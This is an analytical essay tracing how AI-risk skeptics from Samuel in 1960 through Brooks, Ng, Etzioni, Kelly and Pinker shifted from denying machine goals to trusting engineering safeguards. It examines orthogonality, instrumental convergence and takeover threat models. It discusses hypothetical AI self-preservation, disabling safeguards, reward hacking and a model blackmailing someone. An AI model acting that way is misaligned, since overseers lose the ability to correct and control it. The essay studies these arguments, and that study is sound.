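# How Skeptics of AI Risk Moved from "It Cannot Be Dangerous" to "It Will Be Made Safe"

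## The terms of the dispute: goals, intelligence and design

The debate over existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, for instance by escaping human control for good. Skeptics doubt that the risk is serious, and they have given two main reasons. Some argue that a machine cannot have harmful goals, because it wants nothing at all or because real intelligence brings good values with it. Others accept that a machine could have almost any goal but argue that engineers will give it safe ones. Between 1960 and 2026, skeptics seem to have relied less on the first argument and more on the second, although some made both from the start and others still make only the first. Whether this shift is a concession depends on what people meant by a goal, intelligence and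 safe design.

### Objectives and misalignment

An objective is whatever designers build or train a system to achieve. Engineers often write it as a number, either a reward for the system to maximise or a loss for it to minimise. Decision theorists use a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. A system that maximises expected utility scores each available action by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adding up the products. It picks the action with the highest total. This procedure does not check whether the reward, loss or utility function matches what the designers intended.

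Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something other than what its designers or users intended, and it requires no malice. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the everyday example of teaching to the test. A school wants its pupils to understand a subject and measures this by exam scores, so teachers drill them for the exam. Scores go up but understanding may not, even though nobody in the school wishes the pupils ill. A similar problem, called reward hacking, occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. The system learns a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the job. So even a good argument that machines lack hatred or ambition does not rule out misalignment.

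### The orthogonality thesis

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Since a search for good plans can serve any end, a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, or about making paperclips, now the stock example. Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

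Bostrom argued that even if moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent might not work out what is right and do it, because it could plan superbly while lacking whatever other faculty moral insight requires. He noted that David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without some desire would help his case, but he did not rely on it. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom answered that it might be, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in the physical world as well as in theory.

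All of this concerns which minds are possible, but people often hear a much stronger claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the possibility claim from two others that are also called the orthogonality thesis. One is that there is a substantial chance of AI turning out unfriendly. The other is that an AI's goals cannot be predicted from its intelligence, so a superintelligence would almost certainly be incompatible with human life. The post's author ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility. The polls are too small to settle much, but they suggest that readers understand the thesis in quite different ways.

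Bostrom himself wrote in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis makes combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible, but does not make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. In his conclusion he went further and made a claim that needs evidence about engineering. He wrote that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare.

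The weak thesis does not establish how likely a harmful goal is, because developers do not choose goals at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that nearly all of them want AI that is compatible with human life, and that this wish might outweigh even a great deal of technical difficulty. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers likely disaster from possible disaster, but it is too hasty as reassurance, because developers can want a good outcome and still use methods that produce a different one. Bostrom had argued that if designers can make an agent stably pursue the goal they set, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. Whether they can do this is a question of tractability, meaning how hard it is to make advanced AI safe with the time, methods and incentives available. People who accept the whole of the weak thesis can still disagree about whether designers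 will succeed, so the dispute could move on to tractability before anyone had settled how likely a harmful goal was.

### Instrumental convergence

A strange goal, such as only wanting to calculate pi, does not by itself make an AI dangerous. The case for worrying about such an AI rests on a separate argument, made by Stephen Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that harmless goals do not guarantee harmless systems. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

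Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The same reasoning applies to each. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Giving an agent a modest goal does not obviously remove these incentives. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them, count them, and then go on acquiring resources to check the count again,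 as long as checking does not use up anything it cares about.

How much does this predict? Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put the idea into decision theory and came out with a mixed answer. Take a position *t* in which an agent might find itself, and let *L(t)* be the set of lotteries it can bring about from there, a lottery being a probability distribution over outcomes. The value of the position to an agent with utility function *u* is the expected utility of the best lottery in the set:

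$$u(t) = \max_{l \in L(t)} u(l)$$

If position A offers every lottery that B offers and more, then *u(A)* is at least as great as *u(B)* whatever the agent's goals are, because extra options never lower the maximum. In this sense, power is useful for nearly anything.

Most pairs of positions do not nest so neatly, however. Tarsney's proof uses a case with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In position B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, while the rest stay at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0) gets 1 from A and 11/12 from B, so it chooses A. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless gets 1/9 from A and 1/4 from B, so it chooses B. Ranking one position as more powerful therefore can't predict the choice of an agent whose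 goals we know nothing about, and Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of positions can do so.

Tarsney adds that the thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and less in a world of many agents where none can hope for it. Other philosophers are even more doubtful. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them, and that Thorstad finds the existing mathematical theorems on power-seeking far weaker than their reputation suggests. Tarsney also treats the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to want what we want it to want) as a separate premise of the risk argument, and says it is unclear whether that premise is true. Omohundro's "unless" had likewise allowed that designers could counteract the drives, which left open whether they would.

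### Two senses of "intelligence"

One philosophical objection applies to the risk argument before any question of design arises. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The loss of control in the first premise requires general intelligence, which is the human kind to a greater degree. The second premise, known as orthogonality, holds for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals that someone else has set.

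Müller and Cannon doubt that one meaning of intelligence can serve for both claims. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do, so orthogonality would fail. A purely instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to threaten anyone. A chess program, for example, optimises its play on the board and has no information about power stations. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win once someone has switched it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning. Such a limit on its thinking seems arbitrary to them.

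In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could entertain every one of those thoughts, but it would judge any alternative goal by its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for switching. He concedes that the defence fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them, though all three doctrines are contested. He also admits to "a bit of circularity", since he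 assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he set out to defend.

Häggström seems to be right on the narrow point. The ability to step back and find a better means to an end is different from the ability to find a reason to give up that end, and Müller and Cannon conflate the two. But Häggström does not show that the systems people actually build will have a single stable final goal. Even if Müller and Cannon's objection succeeds, it is less reassuring than it looks, because they still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant damage "if designed or used badly".

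### Three skeptical claims

Most skeptical arguments about goals rest on one of three claims. The impossibility claim is that machines cannot have harmful goals, because they want nothing or because intelligence brings good values. The nobody-would-build-it claim is that a dangerous system is possible but no competent developer would make one. The engineering claim is that safe objectives and guardrails must be designed, and that ordinary engineering will produce them. Guardrails are terms, rules or mechanisms meant to stop a system from causing harm while it pursues its objective. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes the engineering claim and proposes a specific design, objective-driven AI, which plans toward a given objective within built-in guardrails.

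One person can hold all of these positions at once, so they need not be stages of a retreat. Heylighen, a Belgian researcher who studies the evolution of goal-directed systems, comes close to doing so in a single paper. He argues that organisms have drives because natural selection removed the ones that failed to keep themselves going, whereas large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, take their goals from the user's prompt. He also thinks orthogonality does not apply to these models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He argues that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose human flesh as raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is the impossibility claim, applied only to language models. He then argues that forcing a model to maximise a single quantity would make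 it less useful and less intelligent, and imagines only "some misguided company" trying it, which is a mild form of the claim that nobody would build it. He still wants guardrails, partly against criminals and partly because a model trying to save a user's job might find material to blackmail the user's boss.

The blackmail example fits poorly with the paperclip one. If learned values rule out a monstrous step toward a goal, they ought to discourage a merely nasty one too, and Heylighen evidently does not trust them to do that reliably. Still, he does not contradict himself. He denies that present language models have drives of their own, but models without such drives could still do harm in someone else's service. He also allows that AI could become dangerous if people let it copy itself, because selection among the copies might produce the self-serving values that he says today's models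 lack. It would be a contradiction to say of the same machines, in the same sense, that they cannot pursue harmful objectives and that engineers must stop them from doing so.

The claims commit a skeptic to different things. A single machine with a harmful goal would refute a sweeping impossibility claim. Evidence about careless or hurried developers bears on whether anyone would build a dangerous system, while the engineering claim depends on how well safety methods work. The engineering claim also depends on the orthogonality thesis, which the impossibility claim rejects. Häggström observes that designers have the most freedom under orthogonality, and that if every superintelligence ended up with the same goal, designers could not give one a different goal. A skeptic who trusts engineers to choose the goals therefore has to assume that goals can be chosen. That skeptic also needs the safety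 work to be finished in time, whereas an impossibility, if it is real, protects everyone without that work.

### What can look like a change of mind

Skeptics in 1960 said that machines had no will, while skeptics in 2026 talk about guardrails. At least three things could explain the change. A person may have revised their view, which can be shown by an outright retraction or by dated statements from the same person, about the same kind of system, that cannot both be true. A person may have held both arguments all along and started emphasizing a different one, perhaps because an opponent focused on design rather than on the nature of minds. Or new critics may have replaced old ones, so that the debate changed without anyone in it changing their mind.

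These positions are very hard to tell apart from short quotations. Heylighen's pages on drives and on guardrails both date from August 2026. Someone who quoted only the pages on drives would count him among those who say AI cannot be dangerous, while the pages on guardrails alone would put him with those who say it will be made safe.

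## Early denials: Samuel against Wiener in 1960, and the critics of Superintelligence from 2014 to 2017

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had an early exchange about machine goals in the journal *Science* in 1960. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a checkers program that learned from experience. He returned to the subject two decades later, so we can also see whether this early skeptic changed his mind.

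### Wiener's warning

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. He also rejected the conclusion that he said people often drew from it, that a machine must always stay subject to its makers, who could step in and change its course at any time. For this reason, he wrote, they laughed off the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

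His main evidence was checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move on a few features, such as the pieces it gains and the mobility it leaves, and gives each feature a weight. If the program just adds up the weighted features, the score of a move *m* is

$$V(m) = w_1 f_1(m) + w_2 f_2(m) + \dots + w_n f_n(m)$$

where each *f* measures a feature and each *w* is its weight. The program makes the move with the highest score. With fixed weights it plays rigidly, and a trick that beats it once may well beat it again. A learning program stops between games, goes through the record of past games, and works out which weights would have fitted best with winning. It then plays on with the new weights. People still choose the features, but nobody chooses the weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had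 programmed them, although they were still clumsy in the endgame.

Wiener called this an escape from the programmer's "completely effective control". The phrase is strong for a checkers program, since a programmer who loses to it can still switch it off. But he may no longer know why it makes its moves, and Wiener's next step needed only that. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand every part of a machine's behavior, but said they might not do so before it had finished its task. He gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react and brake.

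Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles can be healthy but the brain gets no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. An off switch has the same weakness, because it only helps someone who knows when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he could not sell, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

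Wiener's military example was worse. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Fighting enough real wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity first, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

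Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In his argument, the danger arises only when the objective differs from what people meant and the machine acts too fast, or too irreversibly, for them to correct it. The argument does not require the machine to want anything. According to the newsletter Pessimists Archive, Wiener had already made part of this argument in a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, where he wrote that machines would do what we asked of them, which might not be what we ought to have asked.

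Wiener also compared machines to beings with wills of their own. He wrote that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but could not fully have both, since a clever Greek slave must often have ended up controlling his Roman master. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him also has a will of his own, although Wiener offered the story as a case of literal-minded magic. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" suits his argument better, because in it a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. The bottle factory example does not depend on the slave or the genie, but both gave critics something easier to attack.

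### Samuel's reply

In *Science* on 16 September 1960, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also restated the popular belief that Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, except in an infrequent malfunction. Pessimists Archive quotes the jab he attached to this claim, "Wiener to the contrary".

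Samuel next argued that the intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer". He wrote that a machine cannot do anything until someone has instructed it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

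This last step is weaker than it sounds. Many philosophers think that people have wills and that their actions also have ordinary physical causes, so they would not accept that these are the only two options. Wiener did not need to challenge this step, because his bottle factory has no will and ruins its owner by following the owner's instructions.

The phrase "subsidiary intentions" comes close to describing the intermediate aims of instrumental convergence. Suppose a checkers program gives up one piece so that it can capture two later. The programmer intended it to win and gave it a rule for choosing moves, but he never thought of that particular sacrifice. The sacrifice is a subsidiary intention by Samuel's definition. Now suppose a much more capable program runs a factory, can represent the possibility of being switched off, and has a rule telling it to take whatever steps raise output.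 Staying switched on would also be a subsidiary intention, and it would come from the programmer's own instructions.

So Samuel accepted the mechanism that produces such aims, though not the convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom later predicted. He could have answered, much as Müller and Cannon did about chess programs, that a program derives aims only from what its rules let it consider. That would have been a good answer for the machines of 1960, but it relies on the machine's limits, not on its lack of will.

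"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" has a similar problem. It is true if it means that a program's results follow from its code and data, but false if it means that the programmer foresaw them, since a learning rule produced the weights that beat the programmer at checkers. Euclid's theorems likewise follow from his axioms, yet people who knew the axioms still had to discover the theorems. Wiener's warning concerned results that nobody foresaw. Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" also leaves out Wiener's worry that what people specify can differ from what they intend. The owner of the bottle factory presumably intended to make a profit, but he specified output, and no part of the machinery malfunctioned.

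### Samuel in 1981

Samuel does not seem to have changed his view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he wrote comments on a 1952 essay by Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener in his later years of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

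Samuel liked Wiener's 1952 essay much better. In it Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines did not come from an independent will, and that machines merely gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". In a version dated a day later, Samuel (1981) added that this conclusion was "still valid" even though computers had since become more complex.

By 1981, Samuel had endorsed, in Wiener's own words, a description that fits Wiener's 1960 example. A bottle factory that keeps producing after demand has gone is a good example of human stupidity in material form. Samuel's remaining complaint was that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". That complaint is about who deserves the blame, and accepting it would not save the factory owner from bankruptcy.

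Samuel's claim about the record was better supported. By 1981, twenty-one years after Wiener's warning, no machine had caused a catastrophe, and computers had become useful nearly everywhere. But Wiener had warned about machines that people could not interrupt in time, and most computers in 1981 were not like that.

Samuel's view is also closer to the engineering claim than it appears. If every purpose in a machine comes from its programmer, then bad results come from bad instructions, and better instructions should prevent them. Someone who believed "the machine has no will" could therefore conclude "we must specify its objective carefully" without retracting the original belief.

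### Machines that want nothing

The dispute reached a much larger public after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears. Among the critics who replied over the next three years, Oren Etzioni and Kevin Kelly named Bostrom, while Rodney Brooks and Andrew Ng responded to the general alarm.

Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued at greatest length that machines have no goals of their own. In a Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he blamed the alarm on a misunderstanding of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. He said deep learning let a program sort its inputs into classes and fit curves to data. It could pick out cats in videos without knowing what a cat is or that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander.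 The method did not give a machine "intent" or "wants", and a malevolent machine would need both an intention to do harm and a good grasp of human motives. He made the same point in a video quoted by The Robot Report, calling AI systems "very narrow tools" without "any intentionality".

This is a good reply to the fear of machines that hate people, but it does not cover misalignment, as Brooks's own example shows. He described the Roomba as perhaps having the most volition of any robot in use. When its acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles the spot until the noise falls below a set level. It has no concept that its real job is to clean a house for the people who live there, or that people exist, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks found this reassuring, which is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but it would be alarming in a machine with real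 power, because the machine would be pursuing a measurable substitute for its purpose with no reason to treat people differently from the furniture.

Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a related point about autonomy. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that the popular dystopian picture is wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". He was right that a program can be intelligent without being autonomous, since it may answer very hard questions but do nothing until someone asks one. However, developers can give a program autonomy if they find it useful, so the distinction is reassuring only while they choose not to.

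The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2015 essay for the website Edge that thinking does not imply a wish to subjugate, and the investor Marc Andreessen still denied in 2023 that AI wants anything. Brooks, Ng, Etzioni and Kelly mostly doubted that anyone would build a superintelligence soon, or at all. None of the four based his case on the other form of the impossibility claim, that greater intelligence brings better values.

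### Too far off to worry about

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave this view its best-known form. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. There might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He thought that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he pointed to translation programs, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

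After making the Mars remark, which people often quote as a denial that AI could be dangerous, Ng told Splinter that hundreds or perhaps thousands of years from now, "maybe there will be some AI that turn evil". He claimed only that he saw no path to that from the software he was writing. He repeated the Mars remark in March 2016, in a version about killer robots reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), and again in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), where he added that he saw "no clear path" to sentient AI. Each time, he said that the loss of jobs was the more serious concern.

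Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works if the danger would build up slowly and in plain view, because people could then wait and deal with it when it came. Wiener had described a process that goes wrong faster than people notice, so the safety work has to come first. Ng also predicted that machines would become so powerful that we would no longer understand how they had arrived at a new move or conclusion, and that we would see this as "sparks of brilliance". Wiener had made the same observation in 1960, but he treated the loss of understanding as the source of the danger.

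Brooks also argued that dangerous AI was far off. In the Robohub essay he wrote that a malevolent AI could succeed only if it had a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools good enough to outmaneuver people, and a deep understanding of humans. He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, there might be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, but that an AI capable of malevolence would take thousands of scientists and engineers and, most likely, centuries.

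Brooks's confidence is hard to reconcile with the evidence he cited. He described a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts, and forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead of when they were writing. Brooks concluded that nobody knows, which is as much a reason to distrust someone who says centuries as someone who says 20 years.

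None of this rules out a machine with harmful goals. Someone who says an evil AI is 300 years away accepts that there could be one and is arguing about when to start work. That argument gets weaker as AI improves, whereas a sound proof that machines cannot have harmful goals would hold however capable they became.

### Kelly's doubts about superintelligence

Kelly (2017), a technology writer, made a more basic objection in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He criticized Bostrom for treating intelligence as a single quantity, like the loudness of a sound, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. The version on his website, The Technium, lists five "heresies": intelligence has many dimensions, so calling anything "smarter than humans" is meaningless; humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs; cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials; the dimensions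 of intelligence are not infinite; and intelligence is only one factor in progress.

These doubts are about whether superintelligence is possible and how much it could do, not about its values. A machine with narrow abilities and a bad objective could do damage even if all five heresies were true.

Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions also proves less than he wants. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". That definition does not require a single scale of intelligence. If one athlete beats another in nearly every event of a decathlon, we can call the first one better without agreeing on how to weigh the javelin against the hurdles. Kelly would have a strong case if gains in one kind of thinking always brought losses in another, because then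 no machine could pull ahead in nearly all of them. But that is a separate claim about how minds work, and it does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions. His remark that intelligence is only one factor in progress seems more useful, since a machine that thinks brilliantly may still have to wait for experiments, materials and people.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, the association sent the survey anonymously to 193 fellows on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016. The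 survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, followed by a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
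| Never | 25% | 20 |

More than nine in ten therefore expected to wait over 25 years or forever. The survey is a useful measure of expert opinion on timing, though the 113 fellows who did not answer may have thought differently. It included no question about danger.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, made this their main complaint in a reply in the same magazine, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken the survey himself and chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni counted that answer as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose it did not see a threat. That would have included Russell, who was arguing that there was one. It would have included Bostrom too, since he had written that the experts in his own surveys did not give enough weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell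 asked whether we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change if they lie more than 25 years ahead.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked researchers about harm. He surveyed the 100 most cited people in the field, and over half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is better evidence on the question in Etzioni's headline, but the 15% is not an estimate of extinction risk, because it combines disappointing outcomes with catastrophic ones. Dafoe and Russell also joked that Etzioni could have used the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, though his survey did not ask about inevitability either.

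Dafoe and Russell answered the argument from distance with an episode from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning against calling a technology impossible. Dafoe and Russell did not claim that superintelligence was near, and the story is weak evidence that it is, because people tend to remember the confident dismissals that failed and forget those that held up.

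Their most important point was that the risk comes from using an optimization process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. They wrote that this does not depend on a machine spontaneously becoming conscious and malevolent. They said that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it. If they were right, then Brooks, who said machines had no wants, and Ng, who said evil robots were far off, were answering a different worry.

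Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said he and his critics agreed that personal attacks should be avoided, that claims about risk should be judged by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. They still differed on many details, he wrote, but "time will tell". He did not address the complaint that his headline was about whether superintelligence was dangerous, while his data were about when it would arrive.

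### The critics a decade later

The survey's first time window ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had expected. Etzioni's 25-year horizon ends in 2041.

Brooks was still making and checking public forecasts in 2026. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) made new predictions about quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and large language models, and included a heading for things that had surprised him and that he had missed eight years earlier. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) retired his long prediction tables, partly because many things had gone differently from what everyone had expected.

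He was still unimpressed by robots. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as writing that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine. This remark resembles his 2014 comparison with a lizard, and it concerns how fast the technology will advance. In it, he neither repeats nor withdraws his claim that machines have no intentions. Ng's 2017 interview and Etzioni's 2016 response are too old to show what they think in 2026.

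## Steven Pinker's arguments from 2015 to 2026

Most of the early critics left only scattered remarks about AI risk, so it is hard to tell whether they changed their minds. Steven Pinker's views are easier to trace because he wrote about the subject repeatedly from 2015 to November 2026. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who writes popular books on language, human nature and progress. His 2015 essay already combined a claim about machine motives with a claim about engineers. Over the next eleven years he continued to make the claim about motives, but he came to trust the engineers less, or at least the companies that employ them.

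### The 2015 essay

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In his reply, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted the computational theory of mind, which holds that to believe something is to store information, to think is to compute with it, and to want something is to be steered by feedback, roughly as a thermostat is. He therefore could not simply argue, as Samuel had in 1960, that a machine has no will, since a machine can have feedback and control. He also allowed that an artificial mind could in principle exceed the human one, but he doubted that anyone would ever have a good enough commercial reason to build it, because a device that drives a car has no need to attract a mate or avoid rotten meat.

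Pinker began his argument about motives by defining intelligence as the ability to use novel means to reach a goal. The goals, he wrote, are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He argued that people who expected clever robots to depose their masters were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Human despots and serial killers got their urges from natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Pinker saw no reason for intelligent systems in general to share those urges. He found it telling that many people who predicted disaster never imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

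The premise is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Pinker found it reassuring and Bostrom found it alarming. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine will not start wanting power just because it is intelligent, but it will not start caring about people for that reason either. Pinker's remark about AI developing along female lines has the same problem. Whatever restrains most people, women or men, from massacring strangers also comes from evolution and upbringing, and a machine does not automatically have it.

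Pinker then asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replied, "Why would it want to?" Omohundro had given a reason seven years earlier. If a safeguard stands between a system and its goal, disabling it is one of the novel means that Pinker's own definition of intelligence covers. Pinker's argument does make it unlikely that a machine would seek domination for its own sake, but the argument is weaker for language models, which learn by imitating text written by humans, who sometimes do seek domination.

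In a separate argument about safeguards, Pinker called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would not build in protections against harm as they went along. They would need no special rules of robotics, only the common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and automobiles. He did consider a form of misalignment in which a system is so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it tramples another, such as human safety. He replied that this worry assumes AI will arrive faster than people can design precautions. He wrote that progress was actually "hype-defyingly slow", and that humans would be "wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

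This is the engineering claim, and Pinker made it in the same short essay as the argument about motives, so he did not retreat from one to the other. Fast progress in AI would not refute the claim that goals are separate from intelligence, because that claim is about concepts. But his reply on misalignment depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve and a guess about how careful its builders will be, and events could prove either one wrong.

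Pinker also wrote that the fear of computers running amok was closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Many people had feared that programs that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Very little went wrong, but governments and companies had spent years and enormous sums on repairs. People still argue about how much of that work was necessary, though some of it certainly was. If AI turns out like Y2K, that may be because many people worried about it and worked to prevent the harm.

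Pinker wrote less about malicious people. He allowed that a human villain could design robots for mass destruction, but argued that the villain would need both a thirst for pointless murder and technical brilliance, and would have to recruit a loyal and competent team, keep the plan secret, and survive stings, blunders and bad luck. He granted that this could happen in theory, "but we have more pressing things to worry about".

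### How table saws and cars became safer

Designers' common sense is only part of the reason table saws and cars have become much safer. Federal rules required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, after the lawyer Ralph Nader publicly attacked the industry's safety record. Carmakers then resisted airbag requirements for years. Around 2000 the inventor Stephen Gass demonstrated a table saw that stops its blade within milliseconds of touching skin. The major manufacturers declined to license it, so he started his own company, SawStop, and American hospitals went on treating tens of thousands of table-saw injuries a year. In both industries, cost, liability and competition kept safeguards from most customers long after engineers knew how to build them.

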